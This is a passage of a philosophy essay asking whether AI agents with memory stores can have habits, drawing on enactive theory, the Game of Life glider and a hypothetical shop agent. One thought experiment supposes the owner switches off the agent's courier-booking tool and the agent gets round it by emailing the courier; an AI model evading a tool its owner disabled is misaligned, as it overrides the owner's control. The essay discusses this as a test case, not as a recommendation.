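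This answer may well be right about the robot. If the robot is only a model, it is no longer a useful precedent for saying that the shop's agent has a habit, but that isn't evidence that the agent lacks one. Suppose someone built the robot out of metal, with the same controller. It would circle a real lamp, and its nodes would still be numbers that fade by a programmed rule. Anyone who denied that this machine had a habit would have to argue that programmed decay is the wrong kind of decay, which the comparison with the robot called into question. The shop's agent is already like the metal robot, because its notes don't stand for other notes and the replacements it sends arrive at customers' doors.

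### The glider

The Game of Life is a better test of the objection, because it is plainly digital and contains patterns that nobody wrote into the rules. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together in steps. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step.

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five cells that are on. After four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal, partly on different cells. The arrangement lasts because each step's arrangement produces the next, much as in the self-production of living things that Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe. A single cell that is on goes off at the next step if none of its neighbours are on. This is close to Di Paolo's condition, since the parts run down in isolation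 and the whole keeps them going.

Yet the update rule doesn't depend on the glider, just as Bittorio's rules don't depend on its patterns. So whether the glider is precarious depends on whether one counts the cells or the rules as its parts. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, offer a way out of this. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility and use the glider to illustrate all three. Each kind, they argue, depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent, and so liable to disintegrate without ongoing maintenance. Precariousness then no longer has to be present or absent in a medium as a whole. The same division applies to the other cases:

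| | Fixed from the outset | Lost without maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | The grid and the update rule | The moving pattern |
| Simulated robot | The body and the rules for fading and renewal | The nodes along a path, and the behaviour |
| Store that deletes notes the agent doesn't act on | The weights, the search and the deletion rule | The notes, and the practice they support |
| Ordinary database | The weights and the search | Neither the notes nor the practice |

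A memory store isn't disqualified just because a person wrote its deletion rule, since the mathematician John Conway wrote the rule of the Game of Life. A deletion rule needn't mention collections or refunds, just as Conway's rule doesn't mention gliders, the patterns that move across the game's grid.

A difference remains in where the limits of survival come from. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul contrast limits set from outside with limits that arise from an individual's own operational closure, and show how to derive the second kind for a glider. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* treats grids like the glider's as a simple artificial chemistry, in which a cell switching on counts as production and a cell switching off counts as destruction.

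A store with a deletion rule falls between the two. Suppose the software deletes a note once the agent has gone 14 days without acting on it, and the agent acts on it at every relevant complaint. If these complaints arrive at random, one every two days on average, the note will last about six years on average before 14 days pass without one. If they arrive every ten days on average, it will last about a month. These lifetimes follow from the rule and from how often complaints arrive, and nobody wrote them into the software. But somebody did write the 14-day limit, and the note disappears because a counter runs out, whereas a glider breaks up because its cells no longer support one another.

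Summaries may come closer to intrinsic decay. When a model summarises an old conversation, no line of code determines which details disappear. A practice that came up once may drop out at the first or second summary, while one that the agent has repeated since the last summary would probably get into the next. The trace would then disappear because the agent had stopped repeating the practice. This is only a guess, but one could test it by summarising conversations that differ in how often the agent performed the practice.

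The glider also helps distinguish being precarious from being easy to break. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't. *Resilient Life* (2020) tested many self-maintaining patterns in the same game against disturbances and found that resilience is rare. But a glider alone on an endless empty grid will travel forever, and it still needs its own activity at every step. A note in an ordinary database needs no activity to persist, though a single command can erase it.

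### Copies and backups

Someone can copy a file exactly without performing the behaviour that produced it. Suppose the shop's memory store deletes the collection notes after a month without collections, and the owner then restores last month's backup. The notes come back intact, and the practice most likely resumes. An overgrown path in the grass can't be restored from a copy, so someone would have to cut it again.

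Backups make the notes less precarious only if they are routinely restored. If the software restores missing notes every night, the notes remain after the behaviour stops, and the store behaves like an ordinary database whatever its deletion rule. If a backup merely sits on another disk, the notes in use still disappear, and the practice stops with them. The mere possibility of restoring something shouldn't disqualify it as precarious. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years and then thaw them, but a growing embryo still depends on its metabolism. If saving and reloading were enough to disqualify something, the robot simulation would be disqualified too.

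An experimenter therefore has to switch off automatic restoration before blocking the behaviour, and check whether the store deletes notes or moves them to an archive the agent can still search. Otherwise a restored file may look like a habit that survived.

Copying also spreads a trace to agents that never performed the behaviour. If the owner gives 20 agents their own copies of the store, stopping one agent's collections affects only that agent's notes. If all 20 share a single store, the other 19 will keep renewing the notes, and the blocked agent will find them intact when the block ends. To find out whether the shared notes would disappear, the owner would have to stop all 20 agents' collections at the same time.

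## Whose habit it would be, and by what norms

If 20 agents that share one memory store have a habit of collecting broken items, it is hard to say whose habit it is. This question rarely comes up for people, because we generally agree where one person ends, but a language model's habit could belong to the weights, a single conversation, one agent and its memory store, or all 20 agents and the store they share.

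Two of the enactive criteria depend on where we draw the boundary of the system that has the habit. A habit has to be adaptive, so something must compensate when its continuation is threatened. It also has to involve sensing and moving, so something must sense and move. Enactive philosophers present their theory of what that something is as a definition of an agent.

### Three conditions for agency

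In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from the idea, common to earlier definitions, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They draw three conditions from this idea and argue that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

*Individuality* means that the system separates itself from its surroundings through its own activity. An observer can call a table, a pen and a lamp a "workplace", but the furniture does nothing to separate the group from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that people give an artefact its identity, while a living thing owns its identity.

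*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment. It need not supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird gets its push from the wind and is still acting. Nor can one rely on measuring which side influences the other more, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for nearly the whole descent. The definition instead concerns control over the terms of the interaction. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment, then

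dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

Both functions depend on a set of background conditions *Q*. So far the two sides are on a par. The asymmetry comes from a further equation, which holds only for some interval *T*:

Δp = H(S)

Here *p* is a part of *Q* that the system can change. The diver uses their leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls them down.

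*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction by norms that arise from its own organisation. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but an agent can fail by its own norms. Four of the cases that Barandiaran and colleagues discuss show why they want all three conditions:

| | Individual | Source of the interaction | Meets a norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
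| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium's metabolism produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. This makes chemicals that feed the metabolism good for the bacterium and chemicals that damage the membrane bad for it. The bacterium helps to keep itself going by swimming towards sugar, which is good for it whether or not a biologist is watching.

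Barandiaran and colleagues' main example is alive, but they state that the organisation they define is not restricted to living things. A computer system could therefore qualify if it had that organisation.

### Norms from a network of habits

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) hold that a person is "a mesh of habits" and becomes a particular someone by acting. Their example is their own struggle as philosophers to get a sentence of the paper right, which metabolism can't explain. Getting it right serves the goal of contributing to philosophy, and that goal belongs to a network of interests and plans that depend on maintaining the identity of a philosopher.

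On the enactive account, even a single habit lasts only if it recurs often enough, in surroundings that allow it, and without changing so much that it becomes a different pattern. Habits in a network also depend on one another. Suppose the shop's agent collects broken items, inspects them, and reports defects to the manufacturer, whose refunds pay for the courier. If the collections stop, the agent has nothing to inspect or report, and the money for collections soon runs out. A missed collection is therefore a failure by the network's norms, whatever the owner thinks of it.

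Habits can also conflict. The agent may be used to collecting first and to sending every replacement within a day, but it can't do both when the courier is slow. One habit has to change if both are to continue. The norm for the whole network is a kind of coherence, in which the habits stay compatible enough for the system to go on behaving.

*Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes a milder way in which habits can act as norms. People often have several equally effective ways to reach a goal and prefer one because it is habitual and comfortable. A preference for one of the shop's two equally good procedures for damaged goods would be an example if practice had created it.

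Egbert and Barandiaran left open whether a single habit is enough for autonomy and agency, or whether these require a self-regulating ecology of habits. In their model, habits affect one another. A robot that always avoids the light, for example, never reaches the states in which a habit of circling it could form. But nothing in the controller adjusts one habit so that another can continue. If norms come from keeping habits compatible, a lone habit has conditions for its survival but hardly a norm that the system could follow or violate.

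### The case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems, and conclude that these systems are not autonomous agents.

On individuality, they argue that people build and maintain a model, while its own operation neither produces nor sustains it. They add that even identifying the system in question is hard. It might be the text that passes through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it processes. They also note that after training, a model keeps no trace of what it processes, except for outputs that return to it as input.

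On normativity, they argue that a model's goals come from outside, through the error measure engineers used in training, and that the model doesn't risk falling apart if it acts badly. As evidence, they point out that models often repeat unproductive answers, and that a model can usually find its mistake when asked about it but never does so unprompted. They grant that a model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour, because the model learned from texts full of human purposes, and that further training keeps the output within bounds people recognise as sensible.

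Barandiaran and Almendros judge models less severely on interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, which then rolls downhill to the next token. But each token joins the input, so the model partly changes the slope. They concede that models can partly escape being merely reactive "by rewriting the landscape they roll through", especially when engineers have built them into agents. This comes close to saying that a model acts on its own traces. They hold that a model still falls short of agency without individuality and norms, and prefer to call ChatGPT an interlocutor automaton, or a "library-that-talks".

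The argument about unnoticed mistakes is the weakest part of this case. Elsewhere, the paper reports that reasoning models now have planning and self-evaluation built in, so such a model may correct a slip halfway through its answer without a user's help. Rafiee and Sutton's *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) usefully separates the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the standards of success are its own.

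Rafiee and Sutton answer no to both questions for language models, arguing that a model learns by imitating human text and needs external signals to evaluate its output. Their first answer seems too strict for an agent that writes a program, tests it and repairs what fails. The agent relies on an external signal, the test result, but a cook who tastes the soup does too. Their second answer is more convincing, because the standard that the program should work still comes from the user or from training.

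### What a memory store adds

Barandiaran and Almendros compare some memory stores to a person's notebook. They also compare a bare model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories. He regains the agency he lost to amnesia by leaving himself notes, pictures and instructions.

This comparison partly helps the other side, because if notes can restore Leonard's agency, perhaps they can give a model some too. The natural reply is that Leonard's notes extend agency he already has, while a model has none to extend. Leonard has a living body with needs of its own, so he is still an agent without his notes, though a badly impaired one.

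The reply is a good one about agency, but it doesn't settle the question about habits. Suppose Leonard reads a note each morning saying that his keys are in the left pocket, puts them back there at night, and writes a new note because the old one has smudged. The pattern sustains itself through the notes, although nothing in his brain has changed. It would be odd to deny that this could be a habit just because a note on paper links one day to the next.

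A store also limits how widely two of the paper's claims apply. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model's own activity doesn't directly affect it, which is true of the weights but false of an agent together with its store. They also write that ChatGPT operates without precariousness. But if a store deletes notes that the agent doesn't act on, the practices that depend on those notes are precarious.

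But the agent keeps working when such a practice lapses. It handles the next complaint in whatever way its training favours, whereas a bacterium that stops feeding dies. If the agent's practices depended on one another, as in the inspections example, losing one would endanger the rest, but an agent that had lost them all would still answer customers. The store therefore weakens the argument that nothing is at stake for a practice, but it leaves the argument about the agent mostly intact.

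### Who or what would have the habit

The weights are the easiest candidate to rule out, because nothing the model does in use changes them.

A conversation changes through the model's activity, and in a repetition loop the model may have written most of the text. But in Jonas's terms, the chat software accords the conversation its identity, because it determines where the conversation ends and which passages count as the model's. GPT-5.2 could apologise for filler it had never written because the software counted that filler as the model's.

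An agent together with its memory store is a better candidate. The agent writes the notes, the notes affect what it does, and two agents with identical weights can become different because of what they have done. But outsiders can replace the agent's parts. If the owner installs a new model and keeps the notes, the practice may continue with different weights. A cell also remains the same cell as its parts are replaced, but it replaces them through its own activity.

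We can draw the boundary without asking the owner by looking for circular dependence. A process belongs to the bearer of the habit if it helps to sustain the practice and the practice helps to sustain it. Customers complain because lamps crack, whatever the shop does about it, so their complaints are part of the environment. If 20 agents share a store of notes, and the notes lapse only when all 20 stop collecting, the habit belongs to the group. If the owner keeps paying for the courier only because collections go well, the owner is part of the bearer too. This rule gives definite answers, but the bearers it identifies may be larger and stranger than anyone had in mind.

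The same rule can include a user, as when a distressed user and a model draw each other into greater intimacy. To find out who has the habit, one could pair the user with a fresh agent, and the old agent, with its store, with a new user. If the pattern continues with the original user, the habit is the user's. If it continues with the old agent and its store, the habit is the agent's. If it stops in both cases and returns when the original two are reunited, the habit belongs to the pair.

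Barandiaran and Almendros give a reason to think that the user often contributes more than it seems. They compare talking to a chatbot to imagining a conversation with an absent friend, where one person supplies both halves. The chatbot's text does come from outside the user, but the user still treats it as coming from someone and completes the exchange accordingly.

### Stable is not the same as adaptive

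A repetition loop can be hard to stop, but nothing in it adjusts to counter a disturbance. After a stray token, the copies still in the context make another copy likely, so the loop tends to resume, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. When a repetition penalty keeps growing, nothing in the loop offsets it, and the loop ends.

Egbert and Barandiaran's model of simulated robots gave the enactive definition its clearest form, but it has not been shown to meet the stricter 2019 version either. They write that some habits may only slightly raise their chances of recurring, while others might reorganise themselves to survive radical changes in their environment, but they leave the study of such adaptivity to future work.

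An agent's ability to spot its errors does not show that its habits are adaptive. If the agent that counts the 30 days for returns from the wrong date notices and corrects the mistake, it has registered a failure by the shop's standards and ended the habit. An adaptive habit of miscounting would instead adjust in ways that kept the miscounting going. Self-correction is therefore evidence about the agent's norms, and it may be evidence against a particular habit.

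Suppose instead that the owner switches off the tool for booking couriers. The agent gets the broken lamp collected by emailing the courier company, and saves a note on how to do this. The practice has survived in a new form, like that of the smoker who goes down to the doorway. But agents learn in training to work around obstacles, and a copy with no history of collections might have sent the same email if asked to have the lamp collected. If so, the workaround would come from a disposition to finish tasks.

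A better test would change only the threat to the habit. Suppose the store deletes the collection notes after 14 days without a collection, and the agent can see both this rule and the date of the last collection. The owner makes the same complaint to copies of the agent whose last collection was one, seven or thirteen days ago. If the same share of each group collects the item, say 60%, the practice is precarious but doesn't respond to danger. If the share rises as the deadline approaches, something is compensating for the danger. A control group would see the same dates without the deletion rule, to check whether the agent collects more often after any long gap. If the agent copies the notes to a safer file instead, it has protected the text without performing the behaviour.

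GPT-5.4's lessons got worse as it revised them, which is discouraging for the idea that agents could compensate by rewriting their own memory. Tallam's reverted self-description doesn't test self-editing, because the experimenter made both the edit and the reversal. One could test it by letting an agent edit its own instructions, restoring the original without telling it, and checking whether it makes the same edit again more often than a copy that had never made it.

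### Tool calls as sensing and moving

*Transforming Agency* says that tools define the "bodies" of agents, but it puts the word in quotation marks. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a model which analyses images has a sensorimotor body. The model receives a picture but doesn't explore a scene, so its actions don't produce new sensations that shape its next actions.

An agent with tools has a loop of this kind, at least in form. The shop's agent searches the orders for "lamp" and gets 300 results, so it adds the customer's name and gets two. Each search affects the results, which in turn affect what the agent does next. The agent can also exploit regularities in this loop. Adding a word to a search usually shortens the list, much as moving one's eyes to the left shifts the scene to the right.

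The enactive definitions of a habit require coordination between sensing and moving, but they don't say that it must be continuous. They therefore don't support the objection that the exchange with a database is too discrete. The exchange does differ from a robot's movement, because a database responds only when it receives a command, while a robot's surroundings keep acting on it as it moves. Egbert and Barandiaran deliberately modelled continuous movement instead of separate stimuli and responses.

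A more serious worry is that an agent may act without depending on the results of its actions. Rafiee and Sutton contrast an enactive system with one that has only learned to predict the order of traffic lights and has nothing else to rely on when the light breaks. One could test an agent by giving a new copy the tool results from an earlier run, whatever commands the copy sends. The coupling between its actions and their results would be real if the copy kept responding to mismatches between the results and its commands by changing course, but not if it behaved just as well as the original.

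Even when an agent is really coupled to its environment, that coupling has to be part of the habit. If the agent writes a collection note only after the courier confirms the pickup, the note depends on a loop through the world. If it writes the note as soon as it has decided to collect, the coupling may have little to do with how the practice sustains itself. Repetition loops in plain text are further from meeting the criterion, because the model's output comes back to it unchanged, so the environment *E* in the equations for agency would have no behaviour of its own.

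Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, accept a simulated body if it has a continuing state that limits what the system can perceive and do, and if the consequences of the system's actions feed back into that state. They deny that Hermes Agent, a personal assistant that keeps notes and a user profile, has a body in this sense. Its notes change its later replies, but Chen and Chen say that this history doesn't limit what the agent can perceive and do, and that the consequences of its actions don't feed back into the history. But if the shop gave its agent a budget, so that every courier it booked reduced what it could do next, the agent would have a state very like the one they require.

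### Different standards for a different question

Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that engineers treat a language as a complete thing that text data can capture, when it is an activity that people take part in. They say that speaking eases one tension between people and creates others, which keep the conversation going. Language therefore requires embodiment, participation and precariousness, and they find all three absent in language models. On this view, a baby that can't yet talk is closer to minimal language use than a program that writes perfect sentences.

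Birhane and McGann conclude that current language models can't be linguistic agents in the way humans are. Linguistic agency is a more demanding standard than having a habit, which nobody expects to require language. They also compare the models to aircraft, from which we learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly. But aircraft still fly, and an agent's practice could likewise be a habit even if we learned little from it about human habits.

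Chen and Chen turned the same three requirements into a checklist for artificial systems. Ordinary chatbots without memory meet none of them, and persistent personal agents meet only the requirement for participation. Six existing systems meet all three. In one, four agents based on language models share a simulated world. Each agent loses power every turn and shuts down permanently if it reaches zero. Agents can persuade one another to transfer power, so what they say affects how long they keep running.

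It is doubtful whether these agents have norms of their own, since a programmer decided that they end when their power reaches zero. Chen and Chen claim only that the systems satisfy an operational definition. Their checklist does show that a conclusion about a bare model need not apply to a larger system built around it.

Functionalists would find most of these requirements unnecessary. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that, on this view, something is a mental state because of the part it plays between inputs, other states and outputs. Someone who reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella is drawing an inference, and a language model can draw the same one. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who considers software a kind of agent, describes systems like ChatGPT as agency without intelligence. By functionalist reasoning, a stored note can support a habit as well as a strengthened connection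 in the brain can, if it does for the shop's agent what that connection does for a person.

Barandiaran and Almendros answer that this view counts too much as action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, while the wind pushing someone towards it is only an event, and not every output of a system is something it does. The objection has force against calling any program an agent. It has less force against a functionalist about habits, who can drop the demand for a living body but still has to show, through experiments that remove notes and block actions, that the note and the behaviour keep each other going.

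### Having a habit and being an agent

A system could be an agent without having habits. It might work out each time which action would best preserve it, and never repeat an action merely because it had acted that way before.

Whether only agents can have habits is harder to settle. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* presents a sensorimotor agent as a self-sustaining organisation of interacting sensorimotor schemes, and Barandiaran and Almendros likewise build such an agent out of habits. If only agents could have habits, no agent of this kind could get started, because an agent would have to exist before the first habit could form. Animals avoid this problem because a newborn is already an agent by virtue of its metabolism, and its habits can form on that basis. A robot or a language model has no metabolism, so its first habits would have to form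 before any agent existed.

Egbert and Barandiaran seem to accept this for their robot, since they credit it with habits while leaving open whether it is an agent. Likewise, even if language models are not agents, the shop's practice of collecting first could still be a habit. Nobody would then have the habit in the full sense that a person has one. The pattern would keep itself going through the model, its memory store and perhaps the owner, without belonging to any of them.
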